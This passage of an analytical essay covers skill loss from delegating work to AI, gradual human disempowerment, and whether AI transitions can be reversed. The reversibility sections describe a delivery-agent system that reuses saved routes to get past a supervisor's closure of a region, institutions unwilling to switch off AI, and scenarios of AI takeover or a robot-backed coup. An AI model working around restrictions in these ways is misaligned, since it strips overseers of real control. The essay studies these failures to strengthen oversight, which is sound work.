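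|---|---|
| 20% | 0.85 |
| 40% | 0.61 |
| 60% | 0.15 |
| 80% | 0.01 |

Most of the loss occurs as delegation rises from 40% to 60%, so an employer that had delegated 40% without much trouble could badly underestimate the effect of going to 60%.

### The threshold, AI failures and compulsory practice

Park and colleagues simulated how skill depends on K, the quality of the AI. They ran 50 simulations for each of 50 values of K, each with 100 people, 200 time steps and some randomness. Average skill stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and 0.05 at 0.95. It fell most steeply near K = 0.85, which the paper calls the critical threshold. Depending on the other settings, this threshold ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92.

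The paper's title refers to a result in ecology, where a richer food supply can destabilize a population of predators and prey. In the paper, a better AI system gives people more reason to delegate, so they practice less and the gap between them and the AI widens. Park and colleagues estimate K for real models by dividing the models' scores on four professional tests by those of human experts. They get 0.57 for GPT-3.5, 0.86 for GPT-4 and 0.96 for GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. They regard these as upper bounds, because a good test score may exaggerate how well a model does real work.

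In this model, AI failures help people keep their skills, but only because people have to do the work themselves during a failure. With K at 0.90, average skill falls to 0.127 if the AI never fails. If the AI is unavailable in a quarter of the time steps, average skill is 0.346, or 2.7 times as high. An employer could get a similar benefit from scheduled practice, without the harm of an unexpected outage.

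Park and colleagues tested such practice rules too. The simulations in this table already include AI failures in 5% of time steps.

| Work that people must do without AI | Average skill at K = 0.90 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

The paper emphasizes that a 20% rule, equal to one day a week without AI, preserves 92% more skill than no rule. That figure is correct but makes the rule sound more effective than it is. The simulated people start with an average skill of 0.8 and still lose more than 60% of it under the 20% rule. Only the 40% rule keeps their average above 0.5, which the paper treats as the minimum for resilience.

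Aviation already has guidance of this kind. Park and colleagues cite two safety alerts from the US Federal Aviation Administration, the first from 2013, that recommend more flying by hand when the workload is low. This gives pilots regular practice at little risk, but mostly in easy conditions, so it may help less with the judgment that pilots found difficult in the simulator.

An employer could also have a fifth of the payments reviewers always work without AI. In the model, they would keep nearly full skill while the others lost most of theirs. Average skill would be about 0.33, much the same as if everyone practiced one day a week. But in an emergency, 20 experts may be more useful than 100 people with about a third of full skill each.

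### How well the model holds up

Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports the rates at which people lose skills, but not the threshold or the two stable states. They call the threshold a hypothesis that follows from the form of their equations, and nobody has yet observed it.

Even the rates are uncertain. The paper calculates each one from a single measured decline. For colonoscopy, it converts the Polish result, a relative fall of 21% over 12 weeks, into a loss of about 2% a week. It describes the doctors as using AI continuously, but they worked without it in 648 of 1,382 examinations (47%). If they lost that much skill while practicing without AI almost half the time, complete reliance would presumably cause a loss of more than 2% a week. If the fall instead came from the change in patients or workload, the estimate has no basis.

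The Norwegian trial is also hard to reconcile with this rate. At 2% a week, the experienced doctors would have lost about a third of their skill over roughly five months of AI use. They either lost much less or recovered most of it within months of giving up AI.

Park and colleagues use a report that 38% of pilots failed basic tasks, and treat this as a 38% loss of skill over 20 years. But the share of pilots who failed does not show how much skill the average pilot lost. In the simulator study, which had 16 pilots, 38% would be only six people.

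The paper's largest test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds, in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022. It uses the share of people on the internet as a proxy for delegation. The model explains 94.6% of the variation in scores with three fitted parameters. But using the internet is very different from delegating work to AI, and the data end before students had ChatGPT. Scores may also have fallen for other reasons, such as curriculum changes or the pandemic. Park and colleagues accept that the analysis cannot establish a cause.

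The good fit may also owe little to the theory. National scores change slowly, so each country's starting score is enough to predict most of the later differences between countries. Two simpler models fit the scores more closely, but the paper ranks its own first because it has fewer parameters. On the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes each extra parameter, the new model gets 521, against 547 for exponential decay and 541 for a straight line fitted to each country (lower is better). However, the new model's equation also needs a starting skill level for each of the 15 countries, and its three parameters do not seem to include these. Counting them would add about 69 points and put the model last.

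The threshold also depends on the simulation's starting conditions. In the equations without randomness, the fully skilled state remains stable for every K below 1, and people who start close enough to it will stay there. The simulated people start with an average skill of 0.8 and delegate a tenth of their work. If they started with more skill or delegated less, they could keep their skills while using a better AI system. A government should therefore not treat 0.85 as a safety limit.

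Once AI becomes better than the best people (K above 1), the skilled state is no longer stable in the model, because even an expert gains by delegating. People then keep the skill only if someone requires or pays them to practice.

### How long recovery would take

The most alarming claim in Park and colleagues' paper is that a society that delegated a skill for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover it, but the paper's equation gives this little support.

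If people stop using AI altogether, D is 0 and the equation for skill becomes dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H). Integrating it gives the time that people with no skill need to reach level H:

t = ln[(H + ε) / (ε(1 − H))] / [α(1 + ε)]

For H = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the logarithm is ln 102, or about 4.6, so recovery to half of full skill takes about 4.6/α. With the baseline α of 0.05, that is 92 time units. The paper gives about 2,000 because it uses 1/(αε) for the recovery time, as if people kept learning at their very slow initial speed. In the model, they learn faster as their skill returns.

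The recovery time grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so if ε were ten times smaller, recovery would take about 50% longer. The paper's sensitivity test is consistent with this, since a 25-fold change in ε changed the recovery time only 2.8-fold.

A timescale of centuries requires a very small α. The PISA analysis gives an α of 0.013, which would mean about 350 years if the time unit is a year. But children start school knowing almost no mathematics and learn half of it in far less time. This α reflects how slowly national averages drift, so it is a poor guide to how fast people can learn a skill they are taught.

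The PISA analysis also gives a very slow rate of forgetting, 0.004 a year. At that rate, a decade of complete delegation would remove about 4% of a country's skill, which the country could recover in about eight years. The paper's conclusion requires combining a fast rate of forgetting from one field with a slow rate of learning from another.

The trap in the model comes mostly from people continuing to delegate. If people keep doing a fixed share of the work themselves, their skill moves toward a single level, however low it started. The unskilled state is stable because unskilled people have good reason to keep using an AI system that is better than they are. To relearn, they would have to accept worse results for a while, which is hard for a company whose competitors are not doing the same.

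Recovery could take longer than the equation implies. The equation is based on the assumption that people can learn by doing the work, but they may also need teachers, manuals and equipment. If the last person who could settle payments by hand has retired, new staff may have to rediscover what that person knew.

Even a fast recovery may be too slow in an emergency. If α were 1 per month, staff who had lost all their skill would regain half of it in less than five months. That would be good for society as a whole, but it wouldn't help a payments network that can tolerate only four hours of disruption, because the operator would have to rely on the skill its staff had on the day the AI failed.

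### When lost skills do not matter

People have long given up skills when better tools arrived, and often used the time for something more valuable. In a letter responding to the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that "skill reallocation" is a better description than deskilling. A doctor who no longer has to search every image for polyps can pay more attention to hidden parts of the bowel, or to deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend regular practice without AI and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. The Polish researchers replied that their study suggests hypotheses and needs to be confirmed by better trials.

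Calculators are the usual example of a harmless loss of skill. Ibrahim and colleagues say it was harmless because calculators are very reliable, arithmetic is a narrow skill, and errors usually have minor consequences. They argue that language models are different because people use them for reasoning, writing and judgment, skills that also help people notice when a model is wrong.

Park and colleagues test the reallocation argument by extending their model to two skills that compete for the same time. If AI takes over one skill and people put all the time they save into the other, their average skill ends up slightly higher. If the AI is good at both, people lose both, however they divide their time. The benefit therefore lasts only while there is useful work that AI does badly, and there is less of that work as AI improves.

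This is only a partial reply, because the extension measures what people can do alone, while van de Sande and colleagues care about what doctors and AI achieve together. People may also develop new kinds of skills, such as supervising AI systems, but these do not come automatically. Sánchez describes a randomized trial in which doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnoses and doctors without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

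In a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the work of reading scans by 44%. Radiologists had far fewer scans to practice on, but making them read every scan unaided to protect their skills would mean missing some of the cancers found with AI. A screening program could instead have them read a small sample of scans without AI first and then check each one with it, so that they keep practicing and no patient loses the benefit of the AI.

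## Loss of human influence without a visible failure

People could keep all their skills and still lose their influence if nobody needed them to use those skills. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen permanently to humanity as a whole. It would not take a sudden jump in what AI can do, and it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner wanted.

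### Why institutions might stop needing people

Governments, companies and cultures have served people partly because they could not work without people's cooperation. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out its orders. A company needs staff and customers, and a political idea needs people to pay attention to it. People also have direct controls, such as votes and purchases, but institutions have more reason to respect those controls while they need people's cooperation. David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, argued in a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast that Western states have treated people well for 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property were the most effective recipe for growth.

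AI could remove the need for human workers by doing the work better and more cheaply. Duvenaud accepts the economists' point that, in principle, there is always some wage at which a person is worth hiring. But employing people might be more trouble than their work is worth, which is one reason companies would not want to hire 12-year-olds even at a dollar an hour. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, predicts that people will first compete with teams of people and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects human values less well, important work could move away from those values before AI has replaced everyone.

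Those who held back from using AI would fall behind their competitors. Once machines performed surgery more safely than people, a hospital that kept its human surgeons would seem reckless. Duvenaud expects countries to face similar pressure. If citizens had no jobs and lived on state payments, many might become full-time activists for larger payments, and a country that gave them little say in government could be more stable and have faster economic growth than its rivals.

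Losses of human influence in the economy, culture and the state could reinforce one another. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture, because people's values affect how they vote, votes affect economic rules, and bad rules can speed up the use of AI, which changes culture further. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a possible result in which elections continue but representatives approve whatever AI systems recommend, so the real choices are made before anyone votes on them.

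### A state that lives on AI profits

Suppose a country taxes all income at 30%. It produces $1,000 billion a year, of which $600 billion is wages and $400 billion is profits. Twenty years later, AI has tripled output, but wages have fallen to $150 billion. The other $2,850 billion is profits, nearly all of them from AI. To make up for lost wages, the government has raised cash benefits from $100 billion to $600 billion.

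| | At the start | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $1,000 billion | $3,000 billion |
| Tax revenue | $300 billion | $900 billion |
| Household income from wages and benefits, after tax | $520 billion | $705 billion |
| Share of that income from benefits | 19% | 85% |
| Share of tax revenue from wages | 60% | 5% |
| Annual revenue lost if half of workers strike for a month | 2.5% | 0.2% |
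| Annual revenue lost if companies move a tenth of profits abroad | 4% | 9.5% |

Household income has risen by 36%, prices have probably fallen, and the government has 50% more to spend on public services. Employment is the only familiar measure that would look worse, and officials might think the benefits had solved that problem.

But workers have lost most of their bargaining power. A strike that once cost the treasury 2.5% of its annual revenue in wage taxes now costs 0.2%, so a finance minister has much more reason to listen to the companies. Most household income is now money the government could cut. The table leaves out votes, which might be enough to prevent such cuts.

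Duvenaud expects the average person to do well early in such a transition, perhaps for a long time, as goods and services get cheaper and better. People would have little influence, but nobody would have much reason to take more from them. He thinks the danger would come later, when the growing machine economy ran short of something people also need, such as land or energy.

### How to measure lost influence

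Public accounts already show how much tax revenue comes from wages and how much household income comes from the state. These measures show how much a government needs its people, but not whether it listens to them.

Researchers could measure loss of human influence by comparing policy with public opinion. ZNetwork's *Why Voting Alone Doesn't Build Democracy* describes a 2014 study of nearly 2,000 American policy decisions by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Average citizens' views had virtually no independent effect on the outcome when they conflicted with those of economic elites or organized business. Repeating the study every few years could reveal a decline, but the measured influence is already near zero, so it couldn't fall much further.

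A government agency could count how often its officials reject an AI system's recommendations. A low rate could mean that the recommendations are good or that the officials have stopped checking them. The agency could find out which by inserting recommendations it knows are wrong. If officials approved 95 out of 100 of these, their approval would be almost worthless as a check.

The hypothetical payments network could measure the share of all refusals that are later reversed. Counting only appealed refusals would leave out the customers who had given up appealing. In culture, researchers could compare the values expressed in work by people with AI assistants and in work by people alone. *Who's in Charge?* raises concerns about this difference.

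*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proposes a scale from 0, where people have no meaningful agency, to 1, where they have strong influence. The paper notes that a score does not show how influence is distributed. A score of 0.5 could mean that everyone has a moderate say, or that half the people have a full say and the rest have none. A low score describes a single moment, so the paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people also have no realistic way to regain their influence.

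### Slow accumulation and sudden takeover

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanent decline. Decisive risk involves an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent system pursuing the wrong goal. In accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

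In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems each disrupt only some parts of society, but the disruptions interact and society gradually loses the ability to correct itself. A decisive catastrophe starts with a single system whose influence quickly reaches everything.

Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a scenario set in 2040. Nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025 are gone, surveillance is widespread, and fake media have made reasonable public debate almost impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments that nobody trusts cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

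Kulveit and colleagues' scenario is also gradual, but it doesn't require a collapse. Basic services could keep working indefinitely while people lost their influence over society. Duvenaud thinks a mixture is most likely, in which a gradual loss of influence makes a sudden seizure of power easier. Today, a coup leader has to persuade many soldiers and commanders, any of whom might refuse, but if robots did the fighting, controlling them could be enough.

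One objection to Kasirzadeh's argument is that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that today's world is far more connected, citing COVID-19, which quickly disrupted economies everywhere. But the world recovered from COVID-19, so the example is better evidence that a crisis can spread than that it can be permanent. Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting disruptions. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to build better monitoring, and recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. For decisive risk, she recommends centralized controls like those on nuclear weapons.

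### How well the premises hold up

Oil-rich states offer some evidence of how governments behave when they do not depend on taxing their people's work. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a future state funded by AI profits to Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman. It says most citizens of such states live in abject poverty, which is wrong for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Their citizens are fairly prosperous but have little say in government, which fits the argument about a hidden loss of influence better than poverty would.

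Norway is a counterexample, because it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Good institutions may therefore survive after a state finds another source of money. But Norway still needs its workers, so we can't learn from it what happens when a state needs almost no workers. Pensioners are another counterexample. They can't strike, yet democratic governments protect their pensions because they vote. But they live in societies that still depend on their children's work.

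AI may not remove the need for people soon. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that today's AI agents are capable but much too unreliable to take over. He expects them to become reliable mostly as people reorganize work around them, and this prospect worries him more than an AI rebellion. Waymo's driverless taxis began in marked-out areas of suburban Phoenix, with new roads and sunny weather. By June 2026 they had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. If other work follows this path, people could have less and less to do because the results are good.

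The evidence on competition is mixed. British financial firms compete hard, but very few of those that use AI agents give them much autonomy. This could change once agents become more reliable. A law can also keep cautious companies from losing out to competitors by imposing the same limits on all of them, though only within one country.

When a loss of human influence in one area causes losses in others, the strength of those links determines whether the losses die out or keep growing. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence over the economy, and each point lost in one area causes a further 0.3-point loss in each of the other two. The losses shrink with each round and total 25 points across all three areas. If each point causes a 0.6-point loss instead, every round is 20% larger than the last, and the losses continue until little influence remains.

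Nobody has measured these links. *Memetic Capture* says recommendation algorithms have already radicalized politics and changed election results, but its only cited source for this is from 2014, too early to cover most of the period. The same links could help people recover, because voters who regained influence over the state could use that influence to change economic rules.

### What people might do about it

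In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences criticizes Kasirzadeh as well as Kulveit and colleagues. He credits them with bringing society into the study of AI risk but argues that they treat it as a passive recipient of technology. In their scenarios, feedback only makes things worse, and people hardly resist. Jedlička calls this technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's metaphor, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through.

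Jedlička identifies several social mechanisms that could change the path. One is interpretation, because people act on what they believe is happening. Depositors who wrongly think a bank is failing can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Similarly, voters who blame AI for layoffs could turn against it, even if the layoffs had other causes.

People also organize against new technology. The Luddites, English textile workers, destroyed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička sees early signs of similar resistance in hunger strikes against AI development, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 writers' strike, which sought limits on AI in creative work. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing than earlier workers. They could come into conflict with the many people whose income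 depends on the AI industry.

Early choices can also fix a technology's direction for a long time. British railway companies fought over the width of their tracks until Parliament settled it in 1846. In the United States, the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one width replace more than twenty others. Decisions about who can download AI models, or what developers train them to refuse, could also last a long time. Countries will also make different decisions. Jedlička thinks the European Union may be better able to absorb job losses because of its stronger worker protections, while China's government can control both AI and the public debate about it. He therefore doubts that people everywhere would lose influence in the same way.

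People may become attached to AI or rebel against it. Jedlička cites a 2026 study by Nozawa and colleagues in which, within days, children bonded with robots that could not speak and turned to them for security when their mothers were away. People who grow up with such companions might defend AI politically. But people who feel that AI is limiting their freedom may try to regain that freedom, a response psychologists call reactance.

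Jedlička's title refers to the "technological singularity", a hypothetical point at which AI progress transforms society. A "social singularity" would come when people's expectation of that point became strong enough to change how AI is developed or used. The social singularity could come first and even prevent the technological one. A prediction that people will lose influence to AI could therefore turn out false because it alarmed enough people.

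This is a good objection to any forecast of smooth change, but it is weaker against the claim that people could lose influence, because resistance can fail, as it did for the Luddites. Conflict could also speed up the loss if governments responded to unrest with more surveillance, and early choices can lock in a bad arrangement as easily as a good one. Jedlička is also wrong that the gradual accounts include no opposing forces. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk includes temporary recoveries, and Duvenaud expects AI to help people see problems and coordinate, though he doesn't know whether that will be enough.

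Jedlička acknowledges many of these limits. He offers the historical cases as illustrations, has no complete model of when each mechanism would decide the outcome, and accepts that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order. He also thinks events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly interrupted them.

### Votes and shares

In a discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that voters would still have the legal power to change course, and asked why a politician could not win by promising to feed people instead of building monuments to AI. The reader also expected AI companies to return most of their profits to human shareholders, who could spend them as they liked. This might leave a few people with enormous power, but it would not disempower everyone.

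One of the paper's authors replied that politicians already fail to fix some harmful systems, and that owners and even chief executives often know little about what their companies do. The reader answered that companies still mostly serve their shareholders, which seems right for now. The author also expected pressure to give AI systems legal rights, which could eventually let them own wealth.

Duvenaud points out that kings once held nearly all the formal power in England and are now figureheads. This is a useful example of legal authority outlasting real influence, but the change involved open conflict. Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and had him executed in 1649. If people lost power to AI in a similar way, they would probably notice.

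On ownership, Duvenaud compares people to the English aristocrats who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth. In 2025 he noted that ordinary investors could not buy shares in companies like Anthropic, though Anthropic has since filed for a stock-market listing. A more lasting problem is that if no one will pay for human work, people who lose their capital can no longer rebuild it from wages and may never get it back.

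A government could act while it still needs its citizens' support. *Token Taxes* recommends taxing AI use early for this reason. In the example above, workers would have had far more power to win such a tax at the start than 20 years later.

### Advisers that are loyal to their users

Duvenaud calls AI advisers the biggest reason for hope. If everyone had an adviser that understood politics and served their interests, it could warn them about a harmful law and help them organize against it. That could give ordinary people more influence than they have now.

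Advice may not be enough if people can't coordinate. Many people can see a war coming and still fail to stop it. In a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, an essay by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, a co-author of the paper it discusses says the key question is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. The co-author is unsure whether AI diplomats would end an arms race or invent new threats and commitments that make a deal harder.

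Governments might also restrict what AI advisers can help people do. Few people would object if an AI system refused to help build a bomb, but a government could also stop it from helping to organize an effective protest. Officials might then have fully loyal systems while everyone else had weaker ones.

Even a loyal AI adviser might do little for someone who doesn't want to hear bad news. A LessWrong commenter points out that a system that follows people's wishes may also follow their wish to avoid disruption. Another replies that people who do listen would keep their influence. If only 1% of people listened, human influence over the long-term future might shrink a hundredfold, but it would not disappear.

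In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson asks whether handing decisions to AI would be bad. People can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-aligned AI might make better decisions and give people more effective control over their situation. Someone who cares only about good outcomes may agree, but someone who thinks people should govern themselves even when they do it badly will not. Measuring how much influence people have cannot settle that disagreement.

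Davidson also guesses that gradual disempowerment is about ten times less likely than a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power among people. One LessWrong commenter puts the probability of something like gradual disempowerment or extreme concentration of power at about 40%. The estimates are hard to compare because the commenter combines outcomes that Davidson separates.

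### Whether people would notice in time

Davidson suggests that people could respond to these problems as they emerge, whereas they might notice the danger of a takeover or coup too late. There is some support for this, since people were discussing gradual disempowerment while they still had most of their influence. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* introduced the idea to a general audience in October 2026.

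People can notice a change without seeing it as a threat. In *The Public's Response to Democratic Backsliding*, Katherine Clayton (2022) found in large US survey experiments that people considered actions that prepare the way for a power grab substantially less threatening than the power grab itself. The experiments were about politicians. People might be more suspicious of AI, or less suspicious if each step made a service cheaper or better.

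According to Duvenaud, people have a lot of influence now but are bad at coordinating globally. AI could make coordination much easier, but by the time it does, people may have too little influence to affect what is agreed.

Slow changes are also hard to see from one year to the next. Suppose the share of people who could successfully challenge an official decision fell by two percentage points a year. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so two surveys a year apart could miss the fall. After ten years the share would have fallen by 20 points, which a repeat of the survey would easily detect if someone had also carried it out at the start.

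## What it means for a transition to be reversible

Suppose a survey finds that people have lost most of their ability to challenge official decisions, and a government decides to take authority back from its AI systems. Switching them off might take a minute, but people who say "we can always turn it off" may not have asked what would happen afterwards, or whether anyone would choose to do it.

### Four abilities

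To reverse a move to AI, an institution must be able to switch the system off, keep the service going without it, and restore the earlier human arrangement. It must also be willing to accept the drawbacks of doing so. An institution can meet each of these conditions without meeting the next.

In the payments network's fifth year, an engineer can cut off the AI system's access in a minute. But payments would then stop too, because the rules require every payment to be checked and only the AI system checks them.

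Now suppose the operator has kept an old program that uses fixed rules to hold back certain payments, such as any first transfer above $5,000. Without the AI system, most payments still clear, though some customers wait for days and more fraud gets through. But the operator can't restore the review office, because the reviewers have other jobs and the people who trained them have retired.

A hospital may be able to stop using AI and still have good reason not to. Its radiologists could go back to reading every scan unaided, but at the detection rates in the Swedish breast screening trial, a hospital that screens 50,000 women a year would then find about 70 fewer cancers each year. The hospital would want strong evidence of a danger before accepting that loss.

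Willingness doesn't guarantee the other abilities either. After a frightening incident, a government might accept any disruption and still be unable to find every copy of a system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that an off switch is often a practical safeguard, but only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the parts causing it, and do not create a greater hazard by stopping them. Other systems may also have acted on a faulty model's output before it is switched off. If one model sends a false fraud alert and ten banks' agents freeze accounts in response, switching off the model does not unfreeze the accounts.

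### Able to stop but unwilling

Dependence can weaken control without changing anyone's formal powers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes how an organization may keep its legal authority over an AI system and its physical access to the machines, yet find it increasingly hard to intervene because it has no workable alternative. Under its contracts, the payments operator would have the same right to stop the model in the fifth year as in the first.

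The paper does not treat this as inevitable. Retained expertise, tested procedures and an independent fallback all make it easier to stop relying on AI. The fallback must not share the original system's fault, so a second copy of the same model would not be enough.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a method from safety engineering to this problem. An engineer draws the system as a loop in which a controller gives commands, a process responds and sensors report the result. The engineer then looks for cases where harm could result because a command is missing, unnecessary, given at the wrong time or applied for the wrong length of time. For example, a working off switch doesn't prevent harm if the controller never gives the command to use it.

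In one of their scenarios, the people in charge know they should take an AI system offline or restrict it, but do not. The reasons may be economic, operational, political or psychological. The payments operator might worry about losing its cost savings and delaying wages. A minister may have promised a modern payments network, and a chief executive who staked a career on the project may find it hard to believe that anything is wrong.

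An operator can also be rationally unwilling to withdraw a model when other people would bear most of the losses from a failure. Suppose withdrawing the model would cost the operator $60 million, and there is a 5% chance that keeping it leads to a failure. If the failure would cost the operator $400 million, its expected loss is $20 million, so it keeps the model. If the failure would also cost customers $2 billion, the total expected loss is $120 million, twice the cost of withdrawal. A regulator could change the operator's decision by making it pay for the customers' losses.

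Barrett and colleagues worked out their scenarios by reasoning about a simple loop with a human controller, and tried the method on an imaginary intelligence agency. Their analysis is a good checklist, but it does not show how often people refuse to stop a system they know to be dangerous. OpenAI did hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, somewhat to its own disadvantage. But no customers depended on that model yet, so the decision was much easier than withdrawing a system already in use.

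### A restriction that works and has no effect

A supervisor may give the right command and find that it no longer has any effect. Han and Boyle (2026), in *From Emergence to Reversibility*, show how this could happen in a group of AI agents that run a delivery service. Planners issue routes, checkers verify them, dispatchers send out the vehicles, and repair agents maintain the communication links. At first, every delivery needs a new route, so the human supervisor can close a region, for example during a flood, by withholding routes into it while deliveries elsewhere continue.

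Then the agents get better at their work. Checkers save verified routes for reuse, and repair agents learn to restore broken links. Routine deliveries get faster and still follow the rules. The next time the supervisor closes a region, no new routes into it appear, as before. But a checker sends a saved route to a dispatcher over a repaired link, and vehicles enter the closed region, even though every agent has stayed within its role. Han and Boyle call such a restriction "operable but ineffective".

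They compare this with a group that learns the same things but also gets a dispatch gate before the old restriction stops working. The gate lets a vehicle leave only with a current authorization for its region. Checkers can keep their saved routes, because a route is no longer enough to send a vehicle. Throughput and compliance, the usual measures of such a group's performance, look the same with or without the gate, and the difference appears only when somebody tries to close a region.

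Han and Boyle turn this into a formal definition. Let h stand for the system's history and current state, and J for something an authorized supervisor could do. Risk is the worst-case probability that a prohibited effect still occurs within a set period, even if the agents adapt. Service is the amount of useful work that continues. The supervisor chooses a risk ceiling ε and a service floor u. The system is reversible as long as there is at least one J for which

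Risk(J, h) ≤ ε and Service(J, h) ≥ u

This must hold at every step as the system grows, but J can change from one step to the next. An old restriction can lapse if another already meets both limits.

Suppose the chance that any vehicle enters the closed region must be at most 1%, and deliveries elsewhere must be at least 80% of normal. The figures in this table are invented.

| Intervention | Risk before the agents learn | Risk after | Deliveries elsewhere |
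|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold routes | 0.5% | 40% | 95% |
| Use the dispatch gate | 0.5% | 0.8% | 90% |
| Shut everything down | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At first, withholding routes keeps the system within both the risk ceiling and the service floor. Later, only the gate can do this, so a system without a gate is no longer reversible, even though the supervisor has lost no formal power. Shutting everything down meets any risk ceiling but fails any service floor above zero. The definition therefore requires both the ability to stop a harmful effect and the ability to keep the service going.

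A transition can be reversible even if no one restores the earlier arrangement. The agents can keep what they have learned and resume cooperating in a different form. For example, when a closed region reopens, dispatchers may reuse saved routes but not approvals from before the closure. Han and Boyle think stopping should require less evidence than restarting, and they suggest separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it.

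A restriction can also work even when the supervisor lacks good grounds to rely on it. Suppose a dispatcher hands its authority to another agent and nobody records this. The gate may still stop every vehicle, but the supervisor can't rule out a way around it from the records. The supervisor then has to add monitoring, claim less about the gate, or use another restriction with better evidence.

The definition is precise, but it may be hard to apply. Han and Boyle offer a research agenda and have not run the experiments they propose. Nobody knows how to calculate the worst case for agents that keep finding new methods. A gate also works only if every relevant dispatch passes through it. They point out that adding a gate is easy once someone has found the way around the old restriction, but knowing in advance that one will be needed is much harder.

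Whether a system counts as reversible also depends on who sets the limits. If customers insisted on 95% of normal deliveries, the gate in the table would fail and the same system would count as irreversible. The definition requires only that a suitable intervention exist, so a system can satisfy it even if the supervisor would never be willing to intervene.

### Collingridge's dilemma

The dispatch gate is an example of a general problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

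Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted their effects on air quality or social life. Those effects are now plain, but many other things depend on cars. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct efforts to control it.

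Collingridge did not think better forecasting would solve this. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, which means that people can discover a mistake and put it right quickly and cheaply, and that the mistake does little damage. Genus and Stirling set out several of his tests. The table applies them to two ways of introducing AI on the payments network, again with invented figures.

| Test | Close the review office | Keep 40 reviewers and a second supplier |
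|---|---|---|
| How soon would a mistake show? | After weeks of complaints | Within days, from a daily sample |
| How much damage would it do by then? | It could affect every payment | It could affect half of them |
| How long would a correction take? | About a year | One day |
| How much would the correction cost? | $60 million | $2 million |
| What else could the operator use? | Nothing that is ready | The other supplier or the reviewers |

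Genus and Stirling also describe the signs Collingridge used to identify inflexible technology: long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialized infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing built from prefabricated systems, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. AI only partly fits this description. A small firm can start or stop using a chatbot in an afternoon, but the data centers behind it are large, expensive and specialized.

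Large systems are often cheaper to run, so flexibility may mean giving up some economies of scale. Competition makes flexibility harder to maintain. Collingridge thought competition could narrow the range of options, and Genus and Stirling give the example of rivals who all try to perfect the same technology and stop exploring alternatives.

Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, argues that this advice is incomplete. Easily corrected systems cost more, and deciding how much to spend on them requires some idea of how frequent and serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge had said was impossible to predict early on. The cost of monitoring can also be impossible to predict, as it was in 1908 for air pollution from cars.

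Croy also rejects the advice to keep as many options open as possible, because every decision closes some options and opens others. The goal should be to keep the useful ones, which again requires prediction. Croy thinks people can often predict to some degree, and recommends including some easily corrected options among those under development. This seems right for AI in 2026, because test incidents have already shown some of the ways agents can do harm, while most British financial firms still give their agents little autonomy.

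### What it is worth to keep a choice open

Economists can estimate how much flexibility is worth. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions about developing natural land when the development is irreversible and its costs are uncertain. Someone who waits to build may learn whether the land is worth preserving while it can still be preserved. Economists call the benefit of being able to act on what one learns option value, or quasi-option value.

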